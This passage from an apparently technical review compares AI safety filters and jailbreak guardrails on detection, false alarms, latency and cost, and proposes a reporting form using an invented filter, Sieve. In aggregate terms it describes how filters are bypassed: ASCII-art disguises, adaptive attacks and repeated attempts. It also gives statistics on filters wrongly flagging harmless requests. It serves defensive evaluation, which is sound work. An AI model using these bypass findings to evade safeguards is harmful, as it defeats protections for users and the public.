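One test used 1,100 plainly harmful messages and 300 plainly harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. Of the 22 systems with all four measurements, 13 are on the frontier. They include ShieldGemma, which caught only 18% of the harmful messages but was the fastest, and Lakera Guard, which flagged 20% of the harmless ones but has a free tier. A frontier of 13 is not much help to a buyer. Requiring at least 90% detection and at most 1% false alarms cuts it to three:

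| System | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Seconds | Cost per 1,000, one at a time | Cost per 1,000, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 | $0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 | (see below) |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 0.3% | 0.17 | $0.11 | $0.002 |

The cost columns aren't directly comparable because Waibl and colleagues measured costs in two ways. They ran Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard on a rented chip, one message at a time, which leaves most of the chip idle. For gpt-oss-120b they paid a provider's list price, which already reflects the savings from processing many customers' messages together. Measured this way, gpt-oss-120b costs half as much as Qwen3Guard. But when the researchers ran Qwen3Guard in large batches, it cost about a fifteenth as much as gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3Guard therefore dominates gpt-oss-120b for an operator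 who checks stored conversations overnight and doesn't care about latency.

The batched cost should not be paired with the 0.19 seconds, because batching makes each message wait longer. In an earlier abstract, Waibl and colleagues said that specialized filters were about ten times cheaper than general models on this task. In the current version, they say that cost depends more on how the operator runs the filter than on whether it is specialized or general.

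The results for jailbreaks look quite different. Waibl and colleagues used four collections of jailbreak prompts, three of which also contain harmless requests. Many of those harmless requests are written in the style of a jailbreak, to see whether a filter reacts to the wrapping or to the request inside it. On detection and false alarms alone, 6 of 19 systems are on the frontier:

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless flagged | Seconds | Cost per 1,000 |
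|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.11 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68.2% | 6.1% | 0.98 | $0.20 |

Lakera Guard would rank first on detection alone, although it flagged four out of five harmless requests. GPT-5-mini's detection rate was nine percentage points lower than GPT-5.2's, but it raised half as many false alarms and cost a tenth as much. The harmless requests were written in the style of jailbreaks. Ordinary users rarely write that way, so these false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how often a filter would wrongly flag their requests.

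### What the four measures leave out

Every prompt in BELLS-O is fixed in advance. Waibl and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which search for a weakness in a particular model, and they list multi-turn conversations among the benchmark's gaps. Excluding adaptive attacks can make a safeguard look more robust than it is. PIGuard caught 92% of prompt injections in BELLS-O and flagged only 0.3% of harmless messages, but the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 got past it 71% of the time.

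The data do allow a rough estimate of how much a few more attempts would help an attacker. One of the collections contains up to nine versions of each harmful request, disguised in different ways. GPT-5.2 caught 84% of these prompts on average, so one version chosen at random gets past it about 16% of the time. But it caught only 12% of the requests drawn as ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), so someone who tried every version would get at least one past it on at least 88% of requests. They might get a harmful answer less often than that, because many chatbots may be unable to read the picture, and BELLS-O tests the filter without a chatbot behind it.

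Most systems are also reported at a single setting. Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its 94.9% detection rate counts "controversial" as harmful, and would fall to 82.3% if an operator let those messages through. Waibl and colleagues gave all the general models the same short instruction, which they chose because it was neutral. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%, so the comparison between those two models depends partly on the wording of the instruction.

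Scoring rules can matter as much as settings. Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes stopped Claude before it gave a verdict. Waibl and colleagues counted each stop as a judgment that the message was harmful, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a false-alarm rate of 14.4% on the jailbreak collections. Without those stops, the rate is 3.5%. Both scoring choices are defensible, and readers can compare them only because the researchers published both rates.

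They also handled uncertainty unusually well. One collection has 8,233 attacks, but all are variations on ten harmful requests. Treating the attacks as independent would give GPT-5.2's detection rate of 94.8% a margin of error of about half a percentage point. After allowing for the repetition, the 95% interval runs from 90.1% to 99.6%. By this calculation, the 8,233 attacks provide about as much information as 155 independent ones.

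### Other benchmarks with several measures

*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) scores guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. It tests 13 versions of existing guardrails against nine attacks, using five measures: how often attacks succeed, how often they get past the guardrail, added delay, memory use and false alarms. All the guardrails except GradSafe, which PromptGuard dominates, are on the frontier. If the five measures were unrelated, about 10 of 13 options would be on the frontier by chance, so finding 12 there is less informative than it sounds. The paper also ranks all 13 by a combined score, which requires weights that can't be derived from the measurements.

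The review counts misses differently depending on where a guardrail sits. An input guardrail misses when it classifies a malicious request as harmless, and an output guardrail misses when it doesn't flag harmful content in an answer. A chatbot will refuse some of the malicious requests that reach it, so an input guardrail can look worse than an output guardrail even if the same number of harmful answers reach users. The review lists the settings of each attack but doesn't plot success against budget.

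Xu and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for relying too much on attack success rate. Their alternative, Security Cube, has seven metrics for attacks, three for defenses and four for the judges that decide whether an attack worked. Measuring the judge is a valuable addition because its errors affect every attack success rate a paper reports.

The same trade-off appears in systems that control robots and other physical devices. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares six guardrails under five attacks on two models and reports a consistent trade-off between effectiveness, usability and efficiency.

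### Searching for good settings automatically

A defense with several adjustable parts can have too many settings to test one by one. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, proposed letting an optimization program choose which to try. The test system was a small Mistral model with four optional safety instructions and a content filter that could be off, mild or strict, which gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 settings. Abdulkadir first tested all of them on 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts, and measured the time each response took.

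The program, Optuna, then tried 24 settings on ten prompts of each kind, using earlier results to decide what to try next. Abdulkadir retested the best five on all 150 prompts. They were about as good as the best settings from the full search, and Abdulkadir reports that finding them took about an eighth of the time. The full search took 48 × 150 = 7,200 model responses. Optuna's trials took 24 × 30 = 720 and the retest took another 750, so together they took closer to a fifth as many responses as the full search.

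The idea is useful, but this experiment is a better demonstration of the method than of any particular setting. Optuna minimized

score = 0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmless prompts flagged + 0.1 × latency

with each term rescaled. A search like this looks for one good point under one set of weights. Finding a frontier takes several searches with different weights, or a program that keeps every setting no other setting dominates. As Abdulkadir acknowledges, a real deployment would probably treat the objectives separately.

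A search also favors settings that score well because of flaws in the measurements. The same classifier served as the filter and the judge. In mild mode, a standard refusal replaced any response that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be harmful, yet the judge still counted 90% of jailbreaks as successful. If the judge used the same 50% cutoff, every response it counted as a success must have been one of those refusals, which it presumably marked as harmful because of the prompt. For harmless prompts, the test counted flagged responses but not refusals, so a setting that refused every harmless request could have scored well.

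The samples are also small. The filter called "strict" blocked only responses rated at least 80% likely to be harmful, so it should let more through than the mild one. But with no safety instructions, its malware success rate was lower, at 38% against 44%, a difference of three prompts in 50. An operator could use automatic search to narrow down the settings, but would then need to test the remaining ones with new prompts and a different judge.

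### Proposals for a common standard

GovAI makes seven recommendations for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse, and the first two aim to make results comparable across companies. Under the first, developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. Under the second, they would report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. The second corresponds to a risk-budget curve plus a measure of how useful the answers are to an attacker who gets past the safeguards.

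The third recommendation is to report on each major deployment rather than once per model, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI also wants companies to give vetted researchers special access as models become more scientifically capable. A company that did so would have at least two operating points, a strict one for the public and a looser one for approved biologists, and a single figure for the model would describe neither.

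GovAI's summary of its recommendations doesn't mention compute or latency, which is understandable in a proposal about preventing misuse, but operators need those figures too. GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results into a judgment of whether a deployment is safe enough against a given kind of attacker. Because each level would specify the kind of attacker, it should lose less information than an ordinary safety score.

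*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how AI developers report evaluations, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It initially covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, not safeguards, but it is a precedent for a similar list for safeguards, which could be quite short.

### A reporting form

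Here is such a form, filled in for an invented filter called Sieve. Sieve reads each exchange with a chatbot and blocks it if a suspicion score reaches a threshold.

| Item | Entry for Sieve (invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A user of the hosted chatbot who knows how Sieve works but sees only the final answers |
| Attacker budget | Up to 100 calls per request, counting refusals and blocked answers |
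| Baseline | The same chatbot with its usual refusal training and no other filter; version and test date stated |
| Cost, first unit | 0.09 seconds of added waiting time, one request at a time |
| Cost, second unit | $0.09 per 1,000 requests, on the same hardware and at the same batch size |
| Harmless use | 10,000 ordinary chats and 300 chemistry questions |
| Attacks | Fixed templates and random variation (both static); revision by a helper model that reacts to Sieve (adaptive) |
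| Success | A separate judge finds a specific, harmful answer to the original request; people check a sample |
| Rule for the headline setting | Of five thresholds, the lowest that adds at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on a separate set of chats; fixed before any attack |

The last row prevents the most tempting kind of cherry-picking. Anthropic chose a threshold in much the same way for its 2025 chemical weapons classifiers. The price and waiting time come from the same run, so nobody can pair the price of a batched run with the waiting time of an unbatched one.

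The threshold sweep shows what the other settings would have given. Attack success is the highest rate that any of the three attacks reached on 200 harmful requests:

| Threshold | Extra refusals, ordinary chats | Extra refusals, chemistry | Success in 1 call | In 10 calls | In 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 30% | 72% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.02% | 1% | 12% | 41% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 3% | 8% | 30% | 66% |
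| 0.5 (headline) | 0.4% | 7% | 5% | 21% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 16% | 3% | 14% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 38% | 1% | 8% | 29% |

The table has a chemistry column because an average over ordinary chats would hide how often chemists are refused. At the headline setting, they are refused more than 17 times as often as everyone else.

These are the separate risk-budget curves at that setting:

| Attack | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls |
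|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Random variation | 2% | 11% | 38% |
| Revision by a helper model | 1% | 21% | 52% |

A paper that allowed only one call would conclude that templates are the main danger and that Sieve stops 95% of attacks, but with 100 calls, templates are the weakest of the three.

With 200 requests, the 95% interval around the 52% runs from 45% to 59%, and the interval around the 5% runs from 3% to 9%. The interval for refusals of ordinary chats is 0.3% to 0.5%, and for chemistry questions it is 5% to 10%. (If human testers find only a few successful attacks in many thousands of queries, a Poisson interval is more suitable.)

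A paper could then summarize Sieve in its abstract: "At a threshold fixed in advance, the best of three attacks succeeded on 52% of requests within 100 calls, compared with 96% without the filter. Sieve refused 0.4% more ordinary chats and added 0.09 seconds." This is hardly longer than a typical claim about attack success, but it includes one operating point, the added refusals and delay, and the attacker's budget.

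### What the form costs to fill in

Five thresholds, three attacks, 200 requests and 100 calls per request come to

5 × 3 × 200 × 100 = 300,000 calls

This is a maximum, since an attack can stop once it succeeds. The tester needs to run each static attack only once, with the filter off, because all five thresholds can be applied to the saved answers and scores. That run can end early only when an answer would get past the strictest threshold. Stopping at an answer that passes only a laxer threshold would leave the stricter ones untested.

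The adaptive attack has to face each threshold separately, so the total is

2 × 20,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 140,000 calls

The list prices and costs in BELLS-O allow a rough estimate of the bill. A call with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about $0.0004 with gpt-oss-120b and about $0.0125 with GPT-5.4. Judging 1,000 answers costs roughly $0.11 with gpt-oss-120b and $0.95 with GPT-5.2.

| Plan | Calls | Inexpensive chatbot and judge | Expensive chatbot and judge |
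|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack at every threshold | 300,000 | $150 | $4,000 |
| Static attacks once, adaptive attack at five thresholds | 140,000 | $70 | $1,900 |
| Static attacks once, adaptive attack at the headline threshold | 60,000 | $30 | $800 |
| The same with 100 requests | 30,000 | $15 | $400 |

Static attacks need no extra calls to fill in the row for the chatbot without a filter, but the adaptive attack needs up to 20,000 more (10,000 in the smallest plan). The estimates also leave out the cost of running Sieve itself, which would be about $27 for 300,000 calls, and the cost of the helper model. The largest omission is probably labor. Two weeks of a researcher's time to adapt an attack to Sieve will usually cost more than any of these bills, and paying people to attack the filter by hand costs even more.

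A small laboratory should first drop the adaptive attack at the four thresholds it doesn't plan to recommend. The static attacks still show roughly how robustness changes with the threshold. The laboratory can also replay its saved adaptive prompts at those four thresholds, as long as it says that an attack adapted to each one would probably succeed more often. This cuts the number of calls from 140,000 to 60,000.

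If that is still too much, the laboratory can halve the number of requests, which would widen the interval around the 52% from about seven points either way to about ten. Readers can allow for a wider interval, but not for a missing adaptive attack or a budget of ten calls, because both make the filter look stronger by an unknown amount. The random variation attack from He and colleagues succeeded about twice as often with 100 calls as with ten. A laboratory that can't afford 100 calls should at least report how many it used next to its attack success rate.
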